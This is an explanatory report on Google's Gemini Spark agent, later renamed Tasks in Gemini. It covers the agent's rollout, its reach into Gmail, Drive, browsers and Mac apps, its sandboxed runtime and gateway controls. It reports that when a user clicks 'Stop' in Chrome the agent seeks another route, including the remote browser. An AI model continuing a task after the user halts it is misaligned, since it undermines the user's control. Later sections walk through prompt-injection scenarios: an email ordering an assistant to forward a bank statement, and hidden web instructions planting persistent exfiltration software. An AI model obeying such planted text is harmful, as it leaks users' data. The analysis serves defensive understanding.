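# Gemini Spark's access to user accounts: oversight, privacy and security

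## What Gemini Spark is and how it became Tasks in Gemini

Gemini Spark is a personal AI agent that Google announced on 19 May 2026 and later renamed Tasks in Gemini. Gemini is Google's name for both a family of AI models and the chat app that runs on them. Spark works in the background on tasks that a user assigns, reading and acting in the user's email, calendar, documents and web browser. In the United States, it can now also call businesses and pay for purchases. At launch, it was available only to subscribers to Google's most expensive plan. By early December 2026, it was free in about 190 countries and territories, though not in the European Union or the United Kingdom.

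An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other software to reach a goal, instead of only answering questions. For example, Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president in charge of the Gemini app, had a minivan whose check-engine light had come on. A chatbot could have told him what the light might mean and listed some garages with their phone numbers, but he would still have had to call them and check their free slots against his calendar. Woodward gave the whole errand to the agent. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), it found the two nearest dealerships on Google Maps, called both at once, waited on hold, booked a service appointment and put it in his calendar, all in under five minutes.

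The story comes from *Put Gemini to work for you*, the post in which Woodward (2026) announced the feature, so it naturally describes an errand that went well. He also acknowledges there that Google has not eliminated mistakes. Mistakes do more harm here than in a chat. If a chatbot picks the wrong garage, the user wastes a phone call, but an agent will already have booked the appointment.

Google distinguishes agents from chatbots somewhat differently. Its product page *Meet Tasks in Gemini* (version of 22 November 2026) contrasts chatbots that "wait for a prompt" with an agent that can take "proactive action on your behalf". The agent's ability to act matters more than its initiative, though initiative is part of the difference. An unrequested weekly summary does little harm if it is wrong, while an email sent to the wrong person does harm even if the user just asked for it.

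### The launch

According to Google's *Release Notes* (2026), Spark's forerunner was an experimental tool named Gemini Agent, released in November 2025 to American subscribers to Google AI Ultra, the company's top plan. It broke a request into smaller steps, used Gmail or Calendar where a step needed them, and could browse the live web. Spark, which followed six months later, focused on work that continues without the user. It runs on virtual machines in Google Cloud, which are computers simulated in software on Google's servers, so the user's devices can be off. PhoneArena's *Every Gemini update Google announced at I/O 2026* (2026) says the agent keeps working "when your laptop is closed and you are asleep".

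At launch, Gemini Spark ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model Google released the same day, and Antigravity, the software around the model. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s new Gemini Spark is an always-on AI agent* (2026) describes Antigravity as a platform for orchestrating AI agents, while Beebom's *Google Announces Gemini Spark, Bringing Personal 24/7 Agentic AI to Everyone* calls it a "harness", the usual term in the field. A language model on its own only produces text. The harness finds any request in that text to use a tool, such as searching an inbox or opening a web page, carries it out, and gives the result back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or needs the user.

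The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote the next day that he prefers to wait for general release because past previews had not matched what the public later got. With Spark, the mismatch was mostly in timing. SiliconANGLE reported that connections to Canva (design), OpenTable (restaurant bookings) and Instacart (groceries) would start on launch day, but the 25 August version of Google's changelog, *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), dates Spark's support for all three to 1 July. The Next Web's headline, *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague*, presented emailing as already available. SiliconANGLE listed it as a planned feature, and Google did not announce that users could forward emails to the agent until November, starting in the US.

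### Tasks, schedules and skills

A *task* is the goal the user hands over. Google's example on the product page is a request to find and track summer interior design internships in New Orleans.

A *schedule* is the time or event that starts a task. In Google's example, the agent goes through the past week's emails every Monday at 9:00, writes a recap and a prioritized to-do list, and blocks out time in the calendar for focused work. The recap and the list are only text for the user to read, but the calendar blocks change the user's account, and the agent may add them while the user is doing something else. Google's *Gemini Spark updates*, from June, includes examples of tasks started by events, such as sending a financial report when a stock reaches a certain price, or a digest of highlights and analysis as soon as a football match ends.

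A *skill* is a set of reusable instructions for a job. Google supplies some ready-made, such as @match-my-writing-style, which uses the user's existing writing to produce drafts in the same voice, and @prep-for-meetings, which assembles a briefing from the calendar and other Google apps. The user can name both in one request, and Gemini can also select a skill itself when a request seems to fit. Users can write their own skills or upload them as text files, which someone else may have written.

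In practice, the terms "task" and "schedule" overlap. Google's own illustration of the internship request shows the agent setting up a check of new listings every Monday morning. A user who means to hand over a single task may therefore be setting up a recurring one.

### From one subscription to most of the world

Google widened access in steps. In the table, the dates up to July come from Google's announcements and changelog, and the November row comes from Woodward's post. The last row draws on *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) and *Agent Gemini Tasks je nově zdarma ve 190 zemích* (Kárník, 2026), which dates the announcement to a Wednesday evening.

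| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Ultra subscribers (beta) | United States |
| 17 June | Ultra subscribers | Wherever the Gemini app works, except the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the European Economic Area, Canada, Nigeria, Australia, India, Hong Kong, South Korea and Japan |
| 14 July | Ultra subscribers, in all the app's languages | The same, but with only the European Economic Area, Nigeria, Switzerland and the United Kingdom still excluded |
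| 16 July | Pro subscribers, in English | United States |
| 17 November | Adults with free accounts | United States, Australia, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea |
| 2 December | Free accounts | 184 more countries and territories |

The European Economic Area is the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Ultra cost at least $100 a month from the day Spark launched. Pro is the cheaper plan, and the $19.99 in the headline of Rijo (2026), *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, is the price that Google dropped to zero in November. The five countries that joined the United States in that first free release had all been excluded in June.

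Google expanded what the agent could do over the same months, and some of the additions matter for safety. On 29 June it let users connect their own choice of apps through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Until then Google had picked the services Spark could use, but now a user could paste in the address of any MCP server, whoever ran it. A day later Spark arrived in the Gemini app for Mac, where it could sort the files in a downloads folder or build a budget spreadsheet from invoices on the disk. This departed slightly from the original design, because work on local files takes place on the user's own computer as well as in Google's cloud.

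On 14 July Spark gained the ability to edit shared documents, spreadsheets and presentations, so the user's colleagues could now see a bad edit. From the same day, users could direct the Gemini app on a Mac from another device. On 30 July Spark became able to work in the user's own Chrome browser as well as in a browser on Google's machines. The 24 August version of Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* tells users that they can take control of "Gemini's browser or the local browser" to type in sensitive details themselves.

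### The change of name

Google phased out the Spark name gradually. On 12 October, Li (2026), in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*, reported two new buttons above the text box, "Chat" and "Task", with a notice from Google about a "new home for Spark". Users had previously reached Spark through a tab in the app's side menu. Two days later, Kerns (2026), in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*, confirmed that the "Task" button was on both iPhones and Android phones, but not yet on the web, and observed that Google was playing down the Spark brand. A test version in September had used the label "Assign".

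There is no single date for the renaming. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, puts it in October, while *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'* (Europa Press, 2026) reported it as news on 18 November, the day after Woodward's post. Nobody suggests that the underlying agent became a different product. Li states that "Task" is Gemini Spark, and Google's help pages from the summer describe an earlier stage of the same product.

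The post of 17 November changed more than the price. Google moved the free version to a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and began to release what it called advanced features, starting in the United States. Rijo, who went through the post and its footnotes, found that Google never itemised them, and pieced the list together:

- The agent can phone businesses, except in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska.
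- Users can give it instructions by text message, if they have an American number with an eligible carrier.
- They can forward emails to it.
- It can make purchases, and in Woodward's example it bought a USB-C charger through Google Pay.

For purchases, Rijo noted, the post specified no geography at all.

What the agent can do depends partly on whether businesses and websites allow it. On Woodward's calls, the agent immediately disclosed that it was an AI, and businesses can opt out of such calls. Steele reports that United Airlines has announced a policy restricting AI agents on its platform.

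### Where things stood in early December

On 2 December Woodward announced the extension to 184 more markets. Simons describes this as growth from six countries, which is right for free accounts, but Ultra subscribers had been able to use Spark across most of the world since July. The December extension opened Spark to a larger and different group of people. Rijo puts the app's monthly users at more than a billion, and someone who notices a new button in a free app may not have given it the thought that people presumably give to an AI plan when they pay $100 a month for it.

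Free accounts have tighter limits, and their schedules run at most once a day, according to Kowalski (2026) in *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries*. That still leaves room for plenty of unattended work, since Kárník reports that the agent can handle up to 15 tasks at once.

The most recent model Google has named for the agent is Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Simons paraphrases Woodward as crediting the December expansion to "new Gemini models", without further detail. The agent remains unavailable in the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area; Kárník confirmed the EEA exclusion on 5 December. Google's August help page also excluded Switzerland and Nigeria. Woodward has said he hopes to bring the agent to Europe next, and Simons attributes the delay to privacy regulation.

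Spark competes with other personal agents, including OpenClaw, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. Willison named OpenClaw as Spark's competitor the day after the launch. Steele reports that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site.

Anyone deciding whether to press the "Task" button faces questions that a chatbot's user could mostly ignore. Which accounts, files and websites may the agent use, and who set those limits? Who checks its work when it runs on a schedule with nobody watching? What could an attacker do with an agent that reads every email a stranger sends? Who pays if it buys the wrong item? Where does the data it has read end up?

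## What the agent can reach in a user's accounts

Suppose a user asks Spark to archive last year's newsletters. To do this, the agent has to get into the user's mailbox, which also holds letters from the user's doctor. Access, authority and autonomy are easy to confuse here. *Access* is what the agent can read or change, including the doctor's letters. *Authority* is what the user meant it to do, which is to archive newsletters. *Autonomy* is what it does without asking, such as archiving several hundred messages at once.

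An agent's access limits the damage it can do. An agent that misunderstands its instructions can forward letters from the user's doctor only if it can open them. Under the security principle of *least privilege*, a program should have only the access its current job needs, and should lose any access it no longer needs when the job is finished.

### Connected Apps

Much of Spark's reach comes through *Connected Apps*, which are services that the user has linked to Gemini so that it can read or act there. In the 24 October version of Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, the list includes Contacts, Google Photos, YouTube, Gemini Notebook, search services such as Maps and Flights, several outside apps, and Google Workspace. Workspace deserves the closest look, since it holds many people's correspondence and files. These are the main actions Google lists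 for it:

| Service | What Spark can read | What Spark can change |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Email threads, which it can search and summarize | Draft, reply, forward, label |
| Calendar | Events and free slots | Schedule, move and cancel events; answer invitations |
| Drive | Files, their contents and metadata | Rename and delete files |
| Docs, Sheets, Slides | Contents and comments | Create and edit |
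| Keep (notes) | Notes and lists | Create private notes and lists |
| Google Tasks (a to-do list app, separate from Tasks in Gemini) | Reminders and to-dos | Add, update and delete them |

Spark could already do most of this in Gmail, Calendar and Drive when it launched in May, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolls out to Google AI Ultra in the US*. Keep and Google Tasks were added about a month later. For Keep, Google lists finding and creating notes but not deleting them. In Google Tasks, the agent can change private entries in bulk without asking.

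Google says Spark can use Workspace data only if the user has connected Workspace to Gemini. The October page does not state which apps, if any, are connected by default. Users turn apps on and off in the Connected Apps settings, and since 21 October there has also been a "Customize" menu. *Gemini is getting a new place to manage apps and skills* (Kerns, 2026) describes the menu as offering more than 40 apps and skills. A quicker way to connect an app is to type @ and its name in a prompt. If the app is not yet connected, Google says, "it'll either be connected or Gemini will ask for your permission", so mentioning an app can be enough to connect it.

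Two features of these connections are hard to reconcile with least privilege. The setting applies to Gemini as a whole, so someone who connected Workspace last year to let the chatbot look up a flight confirmation appears to have met Spark's requirement too, although Spark can do much more with the mailbox. The connection also covers future data. In the 10 November version of *About personalization with Connected Apps*, Google reminds users that Gemini will have access to any data they later add to a connected app, so a person who connects Gmail today is agreeing to let the agent read future emails too.

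The choice of outside apps keeps growing. *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation* (MacRumors, 2026) lists the file-storage service Dropbox and the property site Zillow Rentals among the apps added to Spark over the summer. *Gemini’s latest Connected Apps additions include Target and major grocery chains* (Schenck, 20 November 2026) reported that Gemini was adding the retailer Target, the supermarkets Albertsons and Safeway, and financial services. Spark can use only some of Gemini's Connected Apps, so it may not have access to all the November additions.

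### Apps that users add themselves

Users can also add custom apps through an MCP server. Todoist, a to-do list service, explains how in *Use Todoist in Gemini Spark*. The user opens the Connected Apps settings in the Gemini web app, selects "Add a custom app", enters the address of Todoist's server, signs in to Todoist and approves the permissions it requests. The connection then also works in the mobile app.

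How much access this gives the agent depends on the last step. The outside service decides what its server can do and which permissions to request, and the user accepts or refuses the request. With Todoist, the worst outcome is probably a ruined to-do list. A custom app for a company's customer records could do much more harm, though the user would set it up in much the same way.

### Two browsers

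Spark can also reach accounts through their websites, using two browsers. The remote browser runs on Google's computers and starts signed out of the user's accounts. When Spark reaches a sign-in page, according to Google, it asks the user to confirm "Sign in with Google", the button that lets people sign in to another company's site with their Google account. If the site has no such button, the task pauses until the user takes over and signs in.

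The remote browser then keeps its cookies, the small files that let a website recognise someone who has already signed in. The user doesn't have to sign in again next time, but access granted for one task also remains available for the next. Users can delete this data in Spark's settings, and Google sometimes deletes it for them.

The local browser is the user's own Chrome, where they have already signed in to most of their accounts. Spark works there through a Chrome feature called auto browse and can open every site the user can, including those where they are signed in. When Google connected Spark to Chrome, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) gave the example of scheduling viewings for apartments the user has saved. Chrome asks for permission the first time on each device, and Spark then asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing.

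According to the 26 August version of Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini in Chrome can use a broad range of websites even if the user has not connected the related apps. So if a user turns off Workspace in the Connected Apps settings but is signed in to Gmail in Chrome, the agent can still open the mailbox as a website.

Google says auto browse restricts itself to the sites and actions relevant to the task, so an agent booking a restaurant table should not open the user's email. This restriction is weaker than leaving the email account unconnected, because it works only if the software correctly identifies what is relevant.

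With the user's permission, the agent can also reach sites where the user is not signed in. Google Password Manager, the part of Chrome that stores passwords, signs in for the agent using saved passwords. Google states that the manager does not share these passwords with Gemini. This means the agent cannot paste a password into the wrong form or repeat it in a message. After sign-in, however, the agent has the same access to the account as if it had typed the password itself.

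The agent's permission to sign in is specific to each site, and users can review the list of permitted sites in the Password Manager settings under "Gemini can sign in for you". Removing a site from the list may not end an open session, so a user who wants to keep the agent out may also need to sign out of the site.

Android Authority's *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (2026) objects to how much Chrome holds in one place, including passwords, payment methods, browsing history and many signed-in accounts. The reviewer would hesitate to let an assistant log in to personal accounts at all. The objection has some merit even if every safeguard works as Google intends, because few people could list all the sites where their browser is signed in, whereas someone who connects Dropbox knows roughly what is in it.

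### Files and apps on a Mac

On a Mac, the user links particular folders in the app's sidebar and can revoke access at any time, MacRumors reports. Google promises in its announcement, as carried by TechSpot, that Spark "only has access to the files you give it permission to use". Folder linking comes closer to least privilege than any of Spark's other channels. A user who wants a budget built from invoices can link the invoices folder without linking the one that holds tax returns.

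On 19 November Google gave its Mac app a newer feature that reaches further, "computer use", which lets it navigate apps and websites. *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) presents it as help with such chores. Google announced the feature for the Gemini app generally, though *Gemini's next desktop upgrade could let it handle tasks across your apps* (Keverenge, 2026) had reported in September that its settings were appearing in tests alongside a new Tasks mode.

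The user also has fairly fine control over which apps Gemini may operate. But *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026) notes that an "Always allow" permission carries over to later tasks. It also cites a warning in Google's documentation that Gemini can read multi-factor authentication codes, the one-time codes that many services require in addition to a password. These codes are meant to be seen only by the account's owner, but an agent that can open the messaging app where they arrive can see them too.

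AppleInsider's *Gemini can now control Mac apps, but you still shouldn't let it* (2026) concludes that the security risks make it a bad idea to give Gemini control. This is too sweeping for someone who allows one spreadsheet program for an afternoon, but more persuasive for a user who clicks "Always allow" for the browser, mail and messaging apps.

### Taking access back

Users open and close each channel in a different place, and turning off Spark does not have the same effect on all of them.

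| Channel | How the user opens it | How the user closes it | What stays after turning Spark off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected Apps | In settings, or with @ in a prompt | In settings | Files that Spark created or edited |
| Custom apps | Enters the server's address, signs in, approves permissions | In the Connected Apps settings | Any changes made in the outside service |
| Remote browser | Confirms the task; signs in where needed | Deletes its data in Spark's settings | No saved browser data: Google deletes it |
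| Sign in with Google | Confirms at the sign-in page | Deletes the remote browser's data, or signs out in Chrome | Any account the user has at that website |
| Local Chrome | Permission once per device, then confirmation for each browsing task | Turns off "Let Gemini browse for you" | Chrome's browsing data |
| Saved passwords | Permission for each site | Removes the site in Password Manager | The saved passwords |
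| Mac folders | Links the folder | Revokes access to it | The files, with any changes |

Google says that turning off Spark also deletes the data from code it has run on a remote computer. Schedules stop, but Google keeps them, along with the tasks and their threads. If the user turns Spark on again, paused tasks and schedules resume automatically, so someone who returns after six months may restart a weekly job they had forgotten.

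Google does not list disconnecting apps among the effects, so a user who wants to end the agent's access should probably disconnect them separately. Google says that disconnecting an app leaves Gemini's own record of activity in place, and the user has to delete that record too. If the user clicks "Stop" in Chrome's side panel during a browsing job, Google says, Gemini looks for another way to continue and may switch to the remote browser. To cancel the whole task, the user has to use the button in Spark's text box.

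### The forgotten subscriptions

When Google announced Spark in May, one of its examples was scanning credit card statements for forgotten subscriptions, according to Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you*. Google later renamed the agent Tasks. In November, *Google日常AI代理更名Tasks 即日起開放免費使用* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese report drawing on The Verge, described the agent searching a user's mail for recurring charges.

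The task needs very little. Twelve monthly statements from one card would show every monthly charge many times and each annual charge at least once. The agent has to read them, and it does not have to change anything. What the user opens in order to provide those twelve documents depends on where they are:

| Where the statements are | What the user opens to Spark |
|---|---|
| Attached to emails in Gmail | The whole mailbox, including future mail, plus Drive, Calendar and the rest of Workspace |
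| In a Drive folder | The same |
| On the bank's website | Chrome, with every site where the user is signed in |
| In a folder on a Mac | That folder |
| Uploaded to the task by the user | Those twelve files |

Spark may one day have a more direct route to users' financial information. Google lists Google Wallet as an app that people can connect to Gemini, along with financial account information linked through services such as Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. But Wallet is not on the October list of apps for Spark.

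Spark allows least privilege, meaning that users can give the agent only the data a task needs, but it does not steer them towards it. A user can keep Workspace disconnected, download twelve statements and upload them. Connecting Workspace is more convenient, because finding and downloading the statements is a good part of the chore the user wanted to hand over, and a scheduled monthly check for new charges would otherwise need a new upload each time.

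Searching the whole mailbox has an advantage over reading only the statements in a chosen folder. People who have forgotten a subscription may also have forgotten which card pays for it, and the search could find a receipt for a charge that those statements don't show. This is a decent reason to let the agent read widely, but it doesn't justify letting it forward emails and delete files in Drive. Google designed Spark to request approval before many such changes, which limits the agent's autonomy but doesn't narrow its access.

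Access also outlasts the task. The agent might finish in ten minutes, but the connection lasts until the user remembers to remove it.

### One switch for Workspace

Google's case for this design rests on user choice and integration. Users decide which apps to connect and can disconnect them at any time. Because Spark is Google's own product, users don't have to give their Gmail password to an outside company to have an agent sort their mail. Passwords for other companies' sites also stay inside Password Manager. This is clearly safer than typing passwords into an outside company's tool, because anyone who holds a password can usually do whatever its owner can, and the owner may have to change it to shut them out.

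But that is the weakest alternative to compare with. Outside tools can also connect through permissions. To connect Todoist, for example, the user signs in to Todoist and approves specific requests. Google also regulates how other companies' AI assistants access Gmail. It announced new controls two days before Thanksgiving, and The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports complaints from business customers and developers that the change could make agents harder to build. Integration spares the user from trusting one more company with their mail, but it doesn't settle how narrow the access should be. Google could offer narrow access to its own agent too.

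The critics have the better argument on that question. A June version of Google's *Customize your Gemini in Chrome experience* lists Workspace as a single app covering Gmail, Calendar, Docs, Drive, Keep and Google Tasks, with instructions for turning each app on or off. The 10 November page on personalization still groups them as one connection. A user who only wants help scheduling meetings therefore also gives the agent access to their email. The October page on Spark does not describe a way to let the agent read mail but not send it, or to limit it to one Drive folder. Google already offers that folder restriction on a Mac.

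Outside Workspace, users have finer controls. They can limit the agent's access to saved passwords by site, and its access on a Mac by folder and by app. Google may now offer more controls, as its help index on 23 November listed a page titled "Manage browser and app permissions for tasks in Gemini". The title suggests permissions specific to the agent instead of settings it shares with the chatbot. That would be an improvement, since a user could let the chatbot look up a flight in their mailbox without giving the agent access to it. It would resolve the complaint about Workspace only if users could also set access to Gmail and Calendar separately, and allow the agent to read data without letting it make changes.

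## The secure runtime and what isolation protects

Spark does much of its work on Google's computers, in a managed environment that Google calls a secure runtime. There it may open a stranger's attachment, run code it has just written, or visit an unvetted website. Some of this material will eventually be harmful, and the runtime is meant to limit how far the harm spreads.

A *sandbox* is an enclosure that restricts what a program can access. Spark runs on a *virtual machine*, or VM, a simulated computer that serves as a strong sandbox. Software called a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several VMs, each with its own operating system, memory and disk. A malicious program that takes over one VM can reach only that machine's files. An *outbound gateway* is a network checkpoint that all traffic leaving the sandbox must pass through, and it can block some of that traffic.

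An agent needs access to something outside its sandbox to be useful. A VM with no connection to Gmail would be very safe, but an agent running in it couldn't sort the user's mail. The mailbox is outside the VM, on Gmail's servers, and the agent reads and changes it through a connection the user has approved.

### What Google told its cloud customers

The day after Google announced Spark, Willison looked for information on how it would handle prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads. The best information he found was one bullet point in a post for business customers by Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, titled *Everything Google Cloud customers need to know coming out of Google I/O* (Kurian, 2026). The bullet point describes Spark in Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for organisations, and makes separate claims about machines,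 network traffic and credentials.

He says that every task runs in "a fresh, strictly isolated, ephemeral VM". Because the VM is fresh, a task should start without malicious software left by an earlier one. Because it is isolated, code running in one task cannot read the memory or disk of another. Because it is ephemeral, or short-lived, an intruder loses any access to it when the task ends.

Running each task in a separate virtual machine protects a user's data from the user's other tasks as well as from strangers. If the agent runs a malicious file while sorting newsletters, the file cannot read the tax return that the agent is working on in another virtual machine. But if both tasks can use the same Google Drive, the newsletter task may be able to open the tax return there, or leave a harmful document for the other task to read.

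Kurian claims that all traffic goes through Google's Agent Gateway, which enforces *data loss prevention* (DLP) policies. DLP software searches outgoing material for sensitive data, such as payment card numbers, and can block it. This is meant to stop an agent from sending out confidential data by mistake or because someone has tricked it. A VM doesn't prevent such leaks, since sending data is often part of the agent's job.

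What the gateway blocks depends on its settings. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, by default it allows traffic only to resources that the customer has explicitly authorised, and it blocks outside tools missing from the customer's register. Administrators can loosen the rule on unregistered tools, or run the permission checks in a mode that only records what they would have blocked.

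Screening the content itself is optional and uses a separate Google Cloud service, Model Armor, which customers can set either to block and redact forbidden material or only to log it. Without this screening, a confidential file can pass through the gateway to any authorised destination.

Gemini Enterprise customers may also have to set up the gateway themselves. Google Cloud's *Route Gemini Enterprise traffic through Agent Gateway* tells administrators to create a gateway and attach it to their company's Gemini Enterprise app. It does not mention Spark, so Google may have built a gateway into Spark's runtime, as Kurian's wording suggests. Even then, someone at the company would have to decide what counts as confidential, because no general filter can recognise the code name of an unannounced product.

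Some of these controls became generally available only after Kurian's post. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* date the gateway's rules for traffic to agents and MCP servers to 25 June, and content policies that block sensitive data to 31 August. Google's strongest security promises for Spark concern the Gemini Enterprise version, which Kurian said in May would reach customers "soon". The notes contain no entry for Spark between 26 May and 22 October, though some companies may have had it in a trial.

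Kurian also claims that users' credentials (passwords, or digital tokens that serve the same purpose) stay encrypted and are "never exposed directly to the agent". One way to keep credentials from an agent is to store them in a separate service that adds them to the agent's outgoing requests. Google Cloud's *Set up Agent Gateway* describes an optional service for managing outbound credentials, called Agent Identity auth manager, but Kurian does not say whether Spark uses it.

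Like Password Manager, this arrangement defends against theft but not against an attacker who misleads an agent that is already signed in, because that attacker doesn't need the password.

### What Google has told consumers

Google's early statements to consumers were much vaguer. In July, *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) told Australians that the agent ran on "secure cloud infrastructure". The November announcement gave more detail. According to Newsroom America's summary, Woodward said that each account's tasks run in its own hardware-isolated virtual machine, which is never shared with other users. "Hardware-isolated" normally means that the processor helps to enforce the boundary between virtual machines.

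Kurian promised a separate machine for each task, while Google promises consumers only that different accounts' tasks run on separate machines. Google may also give each consumer task a new machine, but its wording allows one user's tasks to share one. Consumers can therefore rely on Google's word that strangers' tasks run elsewhere, but shouldn't assume that their own tasks are separate from one another.

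The other protections differ too:

| | Companies using Gemini Enterprise | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic | Agent Gateway with DLP policies, according to Kurian | Prompt-injection filters, Google Safe Browsing, and browsing limited to relevant sites |
| Credentials | Encrypted and kept from the agent, according to Kurian | Password Manager keeps saved passwords from Gemini; the remote browser saves sign-in cookies |
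| Custom MCP servers | Off until an administrator lifts a restriction | Users can add their own |
| Who sets the rules | Administrators | The user, within Google's limits |

Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous websites, can help when an agent is about to open a known phishing page. It does not replace DLP, because a legitimate website can still be the wrong place for a user's medical records. The 24 October version of Google's consumer help page does not mention Agent Gateway or DLP.

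The last row of the table probably matters most. A company can employ someone to decide which tools its agents may use. Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) also describes an AI control center, where Workspace administrators can find data protection rules and labels for classifying documents. Someone using a free account at home has to make such decisions alone, often while doing something else.

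Users can also accidentally undo part of the protection for credentials by typing a password into a task's thread, which Google tells them not to do. Once a password is in the conversation, encrypted storage cannot hide it from the agent.

### Saved cookies and files

The remote browser's cookies carry over from one task to the next. According to the same help page, Google also saves files and other data from the remote computer where Spark runs code, and keeps them for later sessions until the user deletes them.

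This can be compatible with a fresh machine for each task, because a cloud provider can destroy a virtual machine, keep its files in separate storage, and copy them into a new machine the next day. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a similar product for developers, with sandboxes that release their computing resources while idle, keep their files, and resume within seconds. Those sandboxes are separate from Spark, but they show that short-lived computing can be combined with long-lived storage. Alternatively, Kurian's promise may not cover the consumer version.

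Either way, saved data brings back part of the risk that a fresh machine removes. Suppose that on Monday Spark reads a web page with hidden instructions and follows them, installing doctored software on the remote computer. Google saves the files. On Thursday the user asks for a household budget. Even if the new session runs on a brand new machine, it loads the saved software, which sends a copy of the budget to the attacker.

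Google acknowledges that prompt injection can lead to malicious commands and compromised software that achieve "persistent data exfiltration", meaning that data keeps leaking out over time. As protection, it recommends deleting the saved data, particularly after sensitive sessions. Spark's settings have separate buttons for deleting the remote browser's data and the remote computer's data, so a user who clears only the cookies leaves Monday's software in place.

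Saved cookies create a different risk because they can keep a user signed in between tasks. If a user signs in to an online pharmacy for one task, the account may still be open when a later task starts. An attacker who misleads the agent during that later task would not have to get past the sign-in page. Deleting the cookies prevents this, but the user then has to sign in again.

Google could reduce the problem by keeping files and cookies only when the user asks. Keeping files makes sense for a weekly task that adds to the same spreadsheet, but not for a single pharmacy order.

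### A stranger's session and the wrong Anna

If malicious code gets into one user's virtual machine, it can find only that user's files on the disk and in memory. To reach other people's data, it has to break out through a flaw in the hypervisor or the processor, or attack a service that many users' machines share, such as the storage for saved files. Isolation is built to stop the breakout. The shared storage needs separate protection, which depends on whether the storage service correctly checks which account each request comes from.

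Isolation protects the first user less, because the code is already inside the runtime with their files. The code can read whatever Spark has put there, and it can send the files out unless something checks the outgoing traffic.

Spark can send a document to the wrong person even when there is no attacker and every part of the runtime works. A user might ask it to email a signed lease to Anna, meaning the landlord, and the agent might pick a different Anna from the contacts. The virtual machine is still isolated, the credential is still encrypted, and Gmail accepts the message because the sender has permission to send it. An attacker who used hidden instructions to make the agent send the lease would be using the same legitimate access.

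Google Cloud lets administrators use a company's gateway to allow or deny access to a tool based on its name and whether it can make changes. If an agent reaches email through MCP, they could allow the tools that read messages and deny the one that sends them. Screening could block the lease if it contained a bank account number in a recognisable format. Google Cloud also offers context-aware policies that guard against "toxic combinations of tools". A company might use one to stop an agent from opening a confidential file and then emailing someone outside the company.

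But all these rules check general features of a message, such as its contents or destination, and can't determine which Anna the user meant. If both Annas are permitted recipients, the rules give the gateway no basis for distinguishing between them. A filter strict enough to block every lease would also stop the user from sending one to the landlord. The user is better able to catch the error, provided that Spark shows the recipient and asks before sending, as Google says it is designed to do.

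### What outsiders can check

Willison hoped in May that Google had made the runtime "bullet-proof", since many people would soon be putting very sensitive data through it. Otherwise, he wrote, Spark could be a top candidate for the "challenger disaster" of agent security, a reference to the space shuttle lost in 1986. He was working from a single bullet point. Google has said more since then, but outsiders still have to take most of it on trust.

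According to Newsroom America, Google says that security red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, regularly test the sandbox. This is a good sign, but its value depends on who the testers were, what they tried and what they found. Neither Google's help page nor Kurian's post gives results from these tests or names an outside auditor.

Independent researchers can report flaws in Google's AI products through its AI Vulnerability Reward Program, a bug bounty scheme. Google says that working with them helped it assemble a catalogue of vulnerabilities and attacks, which it used to build filters for malicious instructions in emails and files. This is useful outside scrutiny of what Gemini reads, but users can't learn from it whether one account's virtual machine can reach another's.

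Google has published far more about the gateway than about the consumer runtime. A company can retrieve its gateway's configuration, see which rules apply, and examine logs of its agents' traffic. Consumers can watch the agent work in the remote browser and see a list of the files it has read or changed, but they have no similar way to inspect the boundary around their virtual machine.

In its paper on secure agents, Google suggests asking how an agent with several users keeps each user's memory isolated. Consumers can test only a small part of this themselves. For example, they could ask Spark to leave a harmless file on the remote computer and have a later task look for it. If the file is still there, saved data is passing between their own tasks. Finding out whether a stranger's task could reach the file would mean attacking Google's systems, which should be left to researchers who have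 permission.

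## Instructions hidden in emails and web pages

A *prompt injection* uses planted instructions to make an agent act against its user's interests. Suppose Spark is summarising a week's mail, and one message from a stranger tells AI assistants to forward the latest bank statement. If the attack works, Spark forwards the statement, and the attacker needed only the user's email address. According to Google, the instructions can also be in a website, document or multimedia file, and the user may not be able to see them.

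Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that the attacker in a *jailbreak* is the user, who wants the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection the user is the victim, which makes injection harder to train away in one respect. A developer can train a model to refuse to help anyone build a bomb, but a request to forward a bank statement is legitimate when it comes from the account's owner.

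Injection also differs from an ordinary mistake, such as sending a lease to the wrong Anna, because it is deliberate. An attacker can search for text that makes an agent fail and reuse it against other people.

### Why the model can't just ignore them

Most software keeps instructions and data apart. A mail program treats the words "delete all files" in a message as text to display. Sometimes a bug lets data run as a command, but programmers can usually find and fix it.

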